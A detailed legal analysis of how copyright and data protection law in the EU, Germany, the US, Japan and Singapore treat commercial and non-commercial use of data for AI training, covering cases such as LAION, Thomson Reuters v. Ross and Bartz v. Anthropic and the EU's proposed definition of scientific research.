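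This finding applies to 2021. Language models can now read such a sentence easily, and Advocate General Szpunar has since been open to opt-outs in terms of use. The same notice might well bar a company from scraping the agency's website today. An association like LAION would then need the research exception, and the outcome would depend on the questions about funding and influence.

### A dataset, not a model

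Neither court decided whether training a generative model is lawful. The only copy in dispute was the one LAION downloaded for its check. The Regional Court expressly left open whether AI training as a whole falls under section 44b, and the appeal court thought the question irrelevant because the check was already text and data mining. Hogan Lovells reports that the appeal court also regarded later use of the dataset for AI training as applied research. The decision did not depend on that view, so a research body planning to train a model should not rely on it.

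In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court took a narrower view of training. According to a headnote in Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), section 44b covers copies that a developer makes while assembling training material but not while training the model. That case is also under appeal. Szpunar has reached a different conclusion under the directive, and the two Hamburg judgments do not settle the disagreement.

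### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

The appeal court allowed a further appeal because the legal questions were of fundamental importance. Preiss (2025) reported in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates* on 22 December that Kneschke was taking the case to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

The judges heard the case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a news agency report of the hearing, quotes no judge on whether LAION should win. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and stressed that the case concerned only the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained a model on it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that text and data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas each of LAION's checks involved one picture and one text. LAION's lawyer called the checks a textbook example of mining.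 The German wording favours LAION on this point, because section 44b refers to analysing "one or more" works.

Koch also explained that the court must refer any open question about the EU directive to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and that a referral could delay a final judgment for a long time. The Federal Court did not rule that day. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), published on 23 November, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

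If the judges agree that the general exception covered LAION, they can dismiss the appeal without ruling on LAION's research status. The highest court would then not have reviewed the Hamburg courts' reading of decisive influence. If the judges find the agency's opt-out valid, they will have to decide whether LAION qualified for the research exception. If they accept the argument that checking one picture at a time is not text and data mining, LAION would lose both exceptions, because the research exception uses the same definition.

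## Copyright where commercial status is one factor or none: the United States, Japan and Singapore

The United States has no copyright exception written for text and data mining, so an American court hearing Kneschke's claim would not have had to decide whether LAION was a research organisation. Universities, charities and companies all rely on the same general defence, fair use, and whether the copying was commercial is one factor among several that a judge considers. Japan and Singapore do have exceptions for data analysis, and companies can use them too.

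### The four factors

Copyhype's *Should fair use give an advantage to certain business models?* sets out the four factors in Section 107 of the US Copyright Act. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is "of a commercial nature or is for nonprofit educational purposes". The second is the nature of the work, and courts protect a novel more strongly than a list of facts. The third is how much of the work the defendant took, and the fourth is the effect on the work's market or value.

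The judge weighs the factors together, and the defendant has the burden of proof. The first and fourth factors usually matter most. A European university can check a definition before it starts copying, but an American one can only compare its plans with earlier cases and estimate how a judge would rule.

### Commercial purpose and transformation

Under the first factor, a use is commercial if the copier stands to profit from the work without paying the usual price. The judge weighs this against how transformative the use is, meaning how much its purpose or character differs from the original's.

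In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the US Supreme Court considered a rap group's parody of the song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The group sold its records, but the court refused to presume that a commercial use is unfair. It held that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts against fair use.

In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the US Supreme Court limited what counts as transformative. The foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, to a magazine publisher. Goldsmith also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines. The court held that when two uses have much the same purpose and the second is commercial, the first factor is likely to weigh against the copier, unless the copier has another justification. The licence counted as commercial even though the foundation is a non-profit.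 The court ruled only on that licence, not on other uses of the portrait, so whether a copy is fair can depend on how it is used.

### A company laboratory and a copy shop

An older case, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), shows how little a defendant's for-profit status can matter. Publishers sued the oil company because its scientists photocopied journal articles. The test case concerned one researcher, Donald Chickering, who had copied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*, mostly to keep in his files. The appeals court thought the trial judge had put too much emphasis on Texaco's being a for-profit company, since Texaco did not sell the copies and any profit from them was indirect.

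Texaco still lost, even though Chickering's research was genuine. The court found that he was mainly building a personal archive, which took the place of extra subscriptions or the photocopying licences that publishers already sold. Much of this reasoning would apply to a university chemist who kept a similar archive, though the court said it was not ruling on people who copy for their own personal research.

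*Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996) concerned a shop that copied book excerpts chosen by professors, bound them into course packs and sold them to students without paying the publishers' fees. The shop argued that the students' use was educational. A divided appeals court agreed that the students' use was non-commercial, but said that the publishers were challenging the shop's copying, which the shop did for profit.

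The shop could not rely on its customers' purpose, and by the same logic an AI company cannot rely on its supplier's. Moreno (2024), in *AI Models' Link To Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question*, reported that companies have tried to, arguing that data from non-profits such as Common Crawl is fair to use because the non-profits collect it for academic research and give it away. Evan Gourvitz, a copyright lawyer whom Moreno interviewed, thought that how a company used the data mattered more than whether it had paid for it, and the Michigan ruling supports him.

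It is less clear whether a company's later use can count against the non-profit. Meaghan Kent, another lawyer in the article, thought courts "could go different ways". If courts judge each copier by its own use, the non-profit should keep its defence unless it was collecting on the company's behalf.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals court ruling on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, went against the developer. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a rival search tool. According to the trial court's ruling, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025), Ross asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused because the two were competitors. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from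 LegalEase, a company whose writers had based many of the questions in the memos on the headnotes.

Ross admitted that its use was commercial. It argued that users never saw a headnote, because the software had turned the headnotes into numbers and returned only passages from public judgments. Judge Stephanos Bibas had sent the fair use question to a jury in 2023, but he later changed his mind and ruled that the use was not transformative, because Ross had taken the headnotes to build a competing research tool. He also found harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever sold any.

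The appeals court agreed on the result. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the judges found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross had access to about ten million free judgments and could have written its questions from those. Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Bibas had decided the third factor in Ross's favor because no headnote reached its users, but the appeals court decided that Ross had taken more than it needed.

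It is uncertain how far the case applies to chatbots. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) pointed out before the hearing that Ross's AI did not generate text, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed directly with the owner of its training material. The ruling also may not stand. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that Ross asked for time until 3 November to seek a rehearing by the full court. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has since filed its request, arguing that the judges "asked the wrong question" at every turn.

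Ross grew out of a competition entry by three computer science students at the University of Toronto, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). If the students had trained the same tool on the same headnotes only to publish a paper, their use would have been much less commercial and would have taken no customers from Westlaw. They would have had a far better defence because of what they did with the tool, not because they were students.

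LegalEase and a subcontractor did the copying, but on appeal Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for what they did. The judges therefore did not have to rule on Ross's responsibility, a question that would matter a great deal if a company paid a university to assemble its training data.

Being a company does not rule out fair use in that court. In April 2026 the court held that UpCodes, a for-profit start-up, was probably making fair use of building standards that it had republished word for word. Governments had written the standards into law, and UpCodes published them so that people could read the law. ASTM, the standards body that sued, is a non-profit. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that Ross relied heavily on this decision, but that the decision depended on ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes was taking its market.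 The law firm Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* warns that the ruling is "not a green light for AI training", because access to the law is a much narrower purpose than training commercial AI on creative works.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

Within days of each other in June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco found that training a language model on books was highly transformative, even though the defendant in each case was a company with large commercial ambitions.

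In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training and its scanning of print books it had bought were both fair use. He did not excuse its downloading of millions of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library. He doubted that any copier could justify pirating a book it could have bought, and his reasoning does not depend on whether the copier is a company or a university.

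In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria treated Meta's use as commercial even though anyone can download its Llama models for free, because Meta expected to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from generative AI. In the LAION case, by contrast, the Hamburg Regional Court treated free release as evidence of a non-commercial purpose and disregarded the organisation's funding. The American approach is harder to exploit, but it requires a judge to predict the eventual source of revenue.

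Meta's commercial purpose did not decide its case either. Chhabria thought the most important question was whether a model could flood the market with competing books, and he expected developers to lose many cases on that ground. The thirteen authors had offered almost no evidence of such harm, so he ruled for Meta on training. His decision covered only those authors and left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them.

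Alsup had dismissed the same worry about competition, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write produces more rival authors. If Chhabria is right, a university that releases a powerful writing model for free could damage the book market at least as much as a company that sells one. The university's non-commercial status would help it under the first fair use factor but do little under the fourth, which covers market harm.

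The judges also disagree about licensing. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data, while Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training licences. Texaco lost partly because publishers already had a working system for selling photocopying licences. As more AI companies pay for text, authors will probably argue that a similar system now exists for training licences. The September ruling does not bind courts in California, which are in a different federal circuit.

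### The price of pirated books

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the authors' legal fees are roughly $101.5 million. If the fees come out of the settlement, about $2,900 per book is left before other costs.

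That sum reflects the risk of going to trial over the downloads. It is not the market price of a licence to train on a book, since Alsup had already held that the training was fair use. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The settlement pays about four times the minimum.

A court must waive these fixed damages for a non-profit educational institution, library or archive that reasonably believed its copying was fair use. A university that makes an honest mistake about the law therefore risks much less money than a company making the same mistake, although a court can still order the university to stop.

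### When a non-profit collects and a company trains

Neither California case involved a non-profit defendant, so the US Copyright Office's training report is still the best official guidance on non-profits collecting data that companies train on. The Office looks at the links between the non-profit and the company rather than relying on the collector's status. A company that funds a non-profit's dataset in order to train on it would have trouble presenting the collection as independent research.

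The US Copyright Office placed training uses along a range. It considered non-commercial research or analysis likely to be fair if the model's outputs do not reproduce parts of the works it was trained on. At the other end, it considered fair use unlikely for a developer that copies expressive works from pirate sources to produce competing content when licences are reasonably available. If a company takes over a research model and sells it as a general writing tool, fair use becomes less likely, even though the company has made no new copies for training.

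This is more flexible than the European rule, because an American judge could consider Kneschke's evidence about funding and early access together, even if it concerned different companies. But the Office's report does not bind courts, and nobody has yet tested its view on a non-profit collector.

### Permission to break digital locks

American law does have one strict status test for mining, in an exemption from Section 1201 of the copyright statute. Section 1201 bans breaking technical locks on works, such as the encryption on a DVD or an e-book, in many cases even when copying the work would be fair use. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from the ban every three years. The Librarian first granted one for text and data mining in 2021 and renewed it in October 2024.

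The exemption covers films and electronically distributed literary works, but not computer programs or collections compiled specifically for text and data mining. Only researchers affiliated with a non-profit institution of higher education, and students or technical staff working at their direction, can use it. The institution must own its copies or hold a licence with no time limit, so an ordinary streaming subscription is not enough. Users may break the digital lock only to mine the collection for scholarly research and teaching, and may view or read the works only to check the findings.

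The institution must also keep the collection secure, and describe its security measures if a rightsholder reasonably asks. Since 2024 it has been able to let researchers from other non-profit universities use the collection for their own mining projects. A company's scientists cannot use the exemption. LAION and Common Crawl could not use it either, since neither is a university.

The exemption removes only the ban on breaking digital locks, so the researcher still needs fair use for the copying. It also has no express rule on what happens to a trained model. A professor who plans from the start to license the model to a company would not be acting solely for scholarship, but it is unclear from the wording whether the same is true if the company first asks for a license two years later.

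### Japan: use without enjoyment

Japan's Article 30-4, in force since 2019, applies to anyone. It permits any necessary use of a work if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses nor to let someone else enjoy them, and it names data analysis as an example. A company that copies a million novels to extract statistical patterns can therefore train a commercial model without a licence.

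The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. In guidance published in 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. It also explained that a developer can have two purposes at once. Someone who trains a model on one illustrator's drawings to reproduce their distinctive features has a purpose of enjoyment as well as analysis, and falls outside the exception. A university researcher could therefore lose the exception while a company training a general model keeps it.

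Article 30-4 permits use "in any way", so it can also cover giving copies to another developer for analysis. The recipient cannot then use those copies as ordinary reading material.

### Singapore: limits on the copies

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which the statute defines to include using works as examples to improve a computer program. This definition describes AI training more directly than the European definition of text and data mining does. The exception is open to commercial developers, and contracts cannot override it.

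Singapore's exception limits how the copier obtains material and what it does with the copies. The copier must have lawful access, so it may not bypass a paywall, and it generally must not knowingly work from pirated material. It may use the copies only for the analysis, and may supply them to others only to verify its results or for joint research related to the analysis. A Singaporean company could therefore train a model on photographs and sell access to it, but even a non-profit could not put those photographs online for everyone to download.

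*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief, describes Asian models as offering near-unrestricted access to data. This overstates the access Singapore allows, since its limits on sharing resemble Germany's rules for researchers. Biga estimates that unrestricted data mining would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035, and that an opt-out rule would preserve €942 billion of that gain. Such estimates depend heavily on the extent to which licensing would slow AI development, which nobody has measured well.

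### The rules compared

The last column of the table concerns copies of the works, since none of these rules says expressly who may receive a trained model.

| Rule | Who qualifies | Purpose | Opt-out | Transfer of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions | Scientific research | No | Not covered; Germany allows limited sharing for non-commercial research |
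| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Any | Yes | Not covered |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access | Non-commercial research only | No | Only with the owner's permission |
| US, fair use | Anyone | Any, weighed with other factors | No | Judged case by case |
| US, section 1201 exemption | Researchers at non-profit universities | Scholarly research and teaching | No | Other non-profit universities may have access for mining |
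| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | Any use without enjoyment of the work | No | Allowed for the same kind of use, unless it unreasonably harms the owner |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone with lawful access | Data analysis, including commercial | No | Only to verify results or for joint research |

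## What counts as scientific research in EU data protection law

A university that may copy a forum post under Article 3 of the copyright directive must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, if the post describes somebody else, such as a neighbour who is ill. The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for scientific research, whether by companies or universities, but it does not define scientific research. The European Commission proposed a definition in November 2025, and more than a year later the EU's legislators have not agreed on one.

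### What the GDPR gives researchers

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation that collects such data for one purpose may not normally use it for an incompatible one. Article 5 treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose. For example, a bank that collected payment records to run customers' accounts could, with suitable precautions, reuse them to study how families cope when someone loses a job.

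Article 5 also lets organisations keep personal data for longer if they use it solely for research. They must usually delete or anonymise it once they no longer need it. A laboratory can therefore keep a training dataset so that others can check its results years later.

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life, unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers research, but only where EU or national law provides for it and protects the people concerned, so a university in one member state may be able to rely on it when a university in another cannot. The exception matters for language models because almost any large collection of forum posts includes people discussing their illnesses and politics. Hospital records will also come under their own regime, the European Health Data Space.

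Individuals also have weaker rights against a researcher than against an ordinary business. A researcher can refuse to erase someone's data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously harm it. A researcher who got the data from elsewhere does not have to contact every person in it if that would take disproportionate effort. National law can also restrict people's rights to see their data, correct it or object to its use.

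In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must use no more personal data than they need, which may mean replacing names with codes, and they must use anonymous data if it would serve as well. They still need a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent. If the same activity serves research and another purpose, the national restrictions on people's rights apply only to the research. For example, a company that uses the same records for a study and for advertising cannot rely on the study to refuse objections to the advertising.

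### Privately funded research

Under recital 159 of the GDPR, courts and regulators should interpret scientific research broadly, to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The test is the purpose for which data is processed. Nothing in the GDPR's articles requires a researcher to be non-profit, and it doesn't matter whether a company has decisive influence over the researcher, which was a major issue in the LAION case. A university gets no research concession when it processes data to run its payroll or advertise its courses.

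EU data protection law reads "scientific research" broadly, but within limits. In their 2020 guidelines on consent, the EU's data protection authorities described it as a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. A company that simply relabelled its product testing as research would have trouble meeting that description, though the guidelines do not bind courts.

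The Data Governance Act, a 2022 EU law on data sharing, uses a narrower meaning of scientific research than the GDPR. Its recital 25, as quoted by Kluwer Copyright Blog, includes research whatever the institution's structure or funding, but excludes research by a business "with the aim of developing, enhancing or optimising products or services". A drug company testing its own new medicine may well be doing scientific research under the GDPR but not under this recital, even if it publishes the results in a leading journal.

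Recital 25 concerns the fees that public bodies charge for reusing data they hold. EU law therefore applies the narrow meaning when deciding who might get a discount, and the broad one when deciding who may refuse to erase a person's data. The reverse might seem more natural, since the individual has more at stake under the GDPR. The best defence of this difference is that a discount is a public subsidy, and taxpayers have little reason to subsidise a company's product development.

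The Commission's proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would repeal the Data Governance Act and move many of its rules into the Data Act. The inconsistency would remain. EARE, the group that campaigned for a broad data mining exception, points out that the package defines scientific research differently for the Data Act and the GDPR. Both EARE and Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers* consider the GDPR definition a better fit for modern research.

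### The proposed definition, element by element

The new definition would become Article 4(38) of the GDPR. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) gives the full wording, which starts with "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". This is circular, so it does little to clarify what counts as research. It is also unclear whether research must be able to support innovation to qualify. If so, a historian who trains a model to date medieval letters might struggle to name an innovation that the work supports. However, the word "also" suggests that supporting innovation is optional.

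Science Europe, which represents public research funders and research institutes, objects to this emphasis in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026. It wants the law to define research by the nature of the activity and its methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation. It also wants the definition to recognise basic research, exploratory research and work that tests whether earlier results can be reproduced.

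The work must also "contribute to existing scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways". The second alternative is very broad, because almost any new software product satisfies it.

The stricter condition is that the project must aim to contribute to "the growth of society's general knowledge and wellbeing". It must aim to increase both, so a useful product is not enough. The wording does not require publication, but a company that intends to keep its methods and findings secret would struggle to explain how they add to society's general knowledge.

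Researchers must also follow the ethical standards of their field. Compliance is fairly easy to check in medicine, where ethics committees review studies before they begin. Machine learning has fewer settled standards for collecting personal data from the web, which is where developers collect the most, so this condition may have the least effect there.

Unlike the UK's copyright exception, the Commission's definition allows research that "may also aim to further a commercial interest". The word "also" implies that profit cannot be the only aim, but this wording could weaken existing GDPR protections. At present, a company may keep data for longer only if it uses the data solely for research. If research can have a commercial aim, a company that also wants to profit from the research might still meet that condition.

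The proposed wording does not require research to follow a method, unlike the Hamburg Regional Court's definition in the LAION case. Adding this requirement would address much of Science Europe's objection and make it harder to pass off ordinary product development as science.

The definition will probably matter outside privacy law. As Wyber points out, Article 3 of the copyright directive uses the term "scientific research" without defining it. So does the AI Act, which excludes systems made solely for scientific research and development. The Commission is also consulting on a single copyright exception for research, which would need a definition too. Legislators could borrow this one without automatically extending the copyright exception to companies, because they could keep the separate requirement to be a research organisation.

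### A university model, a company study and a chatbot

Suppose a university trains a language model on ten years of forum posts to study how slang spreads, and publishes its findings and the model's weights. A chatbot company analyses 100,000 of its users' conversations to find out whether long sessions make people lonelier. It trains a small model to recognise signs of loneliness and publishes its methods and results, whatever they turn out to be. The same company also retrains its chatbot every month on new conversations to give customers better answers, and publishes nothing about it.

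| | GDPR, recital 159 | Data Governance Act, recital 25 | Proposed Article 4(38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University's slang model | Research | Research | Research |
| Company's loneliness study | Research, if it meets the field's standards | Not research if the aim is to improve the chatbot | Research, even with a commercial interest |
| Monthly chatbot training | Probably not research | Not research | Probably not research |

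The company's study is the most difficult case because the company may want both to learn about loneliness and to keep its subscribers. The proposed definition allows both motives. But if the company later builds the loneliness detector into its chatbot, it is using personal data for a new purpose and must justify that use separately. If it had planned to publish only flattering results, a regulator could reasonably doubt that it wanted to add to general knowledge.

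The company could argue that its monthly training is "technological development", a term that appears in both recital 159 and the proposal, and that a better chatbot improves people's wellbeing. Neither argument shows that the company is trying to increase society's knowledge.

A user who complained about the training would be in a stronger position than Kneschke, who had to prove that a company influenced LAION, because the GDPR requires the organisation using the data to be able to show that it complies. But the organisation itself usually first decides whether its work is research, and a regulator may not review that decision until someone complains.

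If the work isn't research, the company may still be able to train its chatbot on the basis of its "legitimate interests", which requires weighing its reasons against the interests of the people in the data. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that member states want to allow AI training on this basis, with a right to object. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a presentation on the package, the EU's data protection authorities saw no need to add such a rule but supported harmonising the definition of research.

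Research status would therefore mainly make it easier for the company to reuse old data, keep it for longer and refuse some requests from users. The proposal would make reuse even easier because, as William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains, it confirms that reuse for research is automatically compatible with the original purpose.

### The opposing definitions in Parliament

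Two committees of the European Parliament share responsibility for the package, and each has a rapporteur, the member who drafts its position. Aura Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, represents the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand, from the Socialists and Democrats, represents the civil liberties committee. Their joint draft report in June 2026 left the Commission's definition largely unchanged. Wyber reports that the two have since proposed opposing definitions.

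Salla's version follows the OECD's manual for research statistics, under which an activity counts as research and development if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. If Salla's definition keeps those criteria, the loneliness study should pass. The monthly training would mostly fail, because the company is repeating a known process and has a good idea of the result.

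Kaljurand would delete the sentence about commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. This addresses a real worry that companies would call their work research to escape ordinary privacy duties. But it could also exclude the loneliness study, because the company's scientists answer to its managers. The public has an obvious interest in that study, and outsiders could not easily do it because the company holds the conversations.

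Other members want no definition, because any definition could become a basis for lighter obligations. Wyber accepts that this concern is legitimate but replies that deleting the definition would leave regulators and courts to decide case by case what counts as scientific research, as they do now. Wyber campaigns for researchers and libraries, who would benefit from a clear and generous definition.

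Members also disagree about whether AI development can count as scientific research. Several amendments would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can qualify if the work meets the general conditions. Amendments from the far left and far right would exclude developing, training or optimising AI. Wyber sees a tension between such an exclusion and the Commission's efforts to recruit AI researchers, which include a science package of nearly €1 billion.

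The exclusion would stop companies from presenting chatbot training as science, but it would also apply to the university's slang model. The amendments that include AI would change less than they appear to, because a developer would still have to meet the same conditions as any other researcher.

Members disagree most over commercial development. Axel Voss, another member of the European People's Party, wants to define research "by its purpose, methodology and contribution to knowledge" rather than by who carries it out. Some amendments on this side would state expressly that work inside a company can be research, or add a reference to competitiveness. Members from the Greens to the far right would remove the reference to innovation to keep the definition focused on core research.

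Voss is right that a company can do science, but a company's purpose is hard to see from outside. A duty to publish the method and main findings within a fixed time would give regulators something to check, and it would separate the loneliness study from the monthly training more clearly than a ban on commercial interests or on AI. Still, a company could publish a paper of little substance to justify a large collection of data.

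### The Council's mandate and the pause in Parliament

Member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, appear to have changed their view of the definition during 2026. An early compromise text seemed to drop the Commission's definition, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the change. Ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October. Five weeks later, Science Europe welcomed the progress in the mandate and proposed further changes to the definition, which suggests that member states had restored some version of it.

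Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, and that Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the likely effects first. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that campaign groups were criticising the AI training plans as a blanket permission, and that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement.

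Talks between the two institutions cannot start until Parliament adopts its position. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments to the package. In October, Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. That now looks optimistic, since Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from Sweden's main business federation dated 7 December 2026, reports that Parliament has paused its negotiations because its largest group, the European People's Party, is divided.

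## Access to health records for public-interest purposes

A company can count as a scientific researcher under the GDPR, but the GDPR does not require hospitals to share their records with it. The European Union's Regulation 2025/327, which sets up the European Health Data Space, will require hospitals, disease registries, drug companies and makers of wellness apps to supply data for secondary use once a health data access body has approved a project. Every member state must have at least one of these public authorities.

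The European Health Data Space Regulation came into force in March 2025, but nobody can apply for access to records under it yet. The rules on secondary use start on 26 March 2029 for most records. They extend to genetic data, clinical trial data and data from research cohorts on 26 March 2031.

### Who may apply

Any person or organisation, for-profit or not, may apply, and the European Commission's *Reuse of health data*, a summary for the public, names companies among the expected users. The Regulation has no rule on decisive influence like the one in copyright law, so an institute that a company controls can apply too. Companies must also share their own data. For example, a drug firm that wants hospital records must make data from its own finished trials available, although the access body must refuse a request that would put trade secrets at serious risk.

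An applicant's location matters more than its legal form. An applicant from outside the EU is eligible only if its country has joined the scheme, or if the Commission finds that the country gives EU applicants access on terms no more restrictive than the EU's own. Countries cannot join before 2035. In *Driving AI Health Innovation through the European Health Data Space*, Cervera de la Cruz, Hazel and colleagues (2026) think a favourable decision on the United States is unlikely soon, because it has no general data protection law. They suggest that American companies work with an EU institution or set up a subsidiary in a member state, since the subsidiary could be eligible.

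### Six purposes and two tests

Article 53 lists the only purposes for which an access body may grant access.

| Purpose | Who may apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Public interest in public or occupational health | Public bodies and those acting for them | Monitoring resistance to antibiotics |
| (b) Health policy and regulation | Public bodies and those acting for them | A regulator checking the safety of a medicine |
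| (c) Official health statistics | Public bodies and those acting for them | National figures on hospital admissions |
| (d) Vocational or higher education in health or care | Anyone eligible | Student exercises in health informatics |
| (e) Scientific research | Anyone eligible | A study that trains a diagnostic algorithm |
| (f) Better delivery of care | Anyone eligible | A clinic comparing its results with other clinics' |

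Access for the first three purposes depends on both the user's status and the purpose, while access for the other three depends on purpose alone. A software company can work on a public health project under (a) only on behalf of a public body.

*D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, March 2026) advises access bodies on how to apply these categories. Officials from Swedish, Finnish, Danish and Austrian health agencies wrote it with a German research network under TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that is preparing for the data space. The guideline is not legally binding and does not represent the Commission's position, so an access body may depart from it.

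On their reading, a public body needs a legal mandate for the particular task to rely on any of the first three purposes. A regional health authority that calculates patient satisfaction scores can rely on (c) only if the law has made it a producer of official statistics. Otherwise, it should apply under (f). A contractor, even one working for a ministry, must likewise show that its contract covers the public task.

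Public status also brings smaller advantages. Public health bodies using the first three purposes get a decision within two months and other applicants within three, though either period can be extended. Member states may reduce fees for public bodies, university researchers and very small firms. The recitals also let access bodies put public institutions ahead of private ones when resources are short. A company doing research under (e) may therefore wait longer and pay more than a public body, even though both are eligible.

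### How algorithm training became part of research

Article 34 of the Commission's original proposal of May 2022, which appears in *Purposes for which electronic health data can be processed for secondary use*, listed scientific research, product development and algorithm training as three separate purposes. A company training an algorithm would have had to show that the work contributed to public health or social security, or to the quality and safety of care, medicines or devices, but not that it was research. Scientific research would only have had to relate to health or care.

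The final law moved product development and algorithm training into the research category and tightened the conditions for research. Research must contribute to public health or health technology assessment (evaluating whether treatments are worth using), or ensure high quality and safety in care, medicines or devices. It must also aim to benefit people such as patients, health professionals or health administrators.

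AI training no longer has its own category, but it can still count as research. Recital 61 interprets research broadly, much as recital 159 of the GDPR does, and includes training AI algorithms that could be used in healthcare. A company can therefore still develop a product, but it can't rely on the training alone, because Andacheh and colleagues advise that algorithm training has to serve a scientific purpose. Many respondents to their consultation wanted AI training to have its own category again, while others feared that companies would find it too easy to meet the research condition.

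The benefit condition does not control what the company charges. Recital 61 calls for new medicines and devices at affordable and fair prices, but no article makes price a condition of access.

### Prohibited uses

Article 54 bans several uses even if the applicant can fit them under one of the six purposes. Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, such as raising their insurance premiums or refusing them a job. It also bans advertising, marketing and the development of harmful products such as tobacco, weapons or services designed to be addictive. National ethics rules can add further limits.

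Marketing is the hardest of these to separate from research, because both can start from the same records. Andacheh and colleagues give the example of a drug company that requests data on what hospital doctors prescribe. If the company wants to find doctors who rarely prescribe its product and advertise to them, the access body must refuse. If it wants to study how treatment varies so that it can develop a better medicine, the request may be lawful. The ban also covers later reuse, so the company cannot give the data to its sales department even after a genuine study.

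That distinction is sensible but difficult to enforce, because applicants who want the data for marketing will not say so. The authors report that some applicants in member states have already disguised their purposes. Studies presented as research into the causes of cancer came from organisations linked to the tobacco industry, and some "post-COVID" projects had no real connection with COVID-19. They concede that access bodies usually detect only significant or systematic misuse.

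### Research or product development?

An academic address does not make a project research under the TEHDAS2 guideline, and a commercial interest does not disqualify it. The access body should look at the aim, the methods and the expected benefit. To check them, it may ask for:

- a research protocol with a recognised scientific method, or proof that the applicant registered the study in advance
- the source of the funding, and evidence that other experts reviewed the project
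- supervision by qualified researchers
- approval from an ethics committee
- a plan for storing, sharing and reusing the data

Applicants do not have to supply every document on the list, which matters because some are easier for universities to get. A start-up can write a protocol and register its study in advance, but it may have no competitive grant or academic supervisor. If access bodies came to expect a grant or supervisor, they would in effect be bringing back a status test.

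Andacheh and colleagues admit that it is still uncertain what counts as scientific research. They give the borderline example of a project that mainly trains an existing AI system and does very little to gain or verify knowledge. They say such a project must have a scientific basis, but they give no threshold. They are also unsure how far an access body can decide whether a project is research without judging its quality. They suggest consulting outside scientific advisers, which would help with questions of method but would not settle how much new knowledge a product developer must produce.

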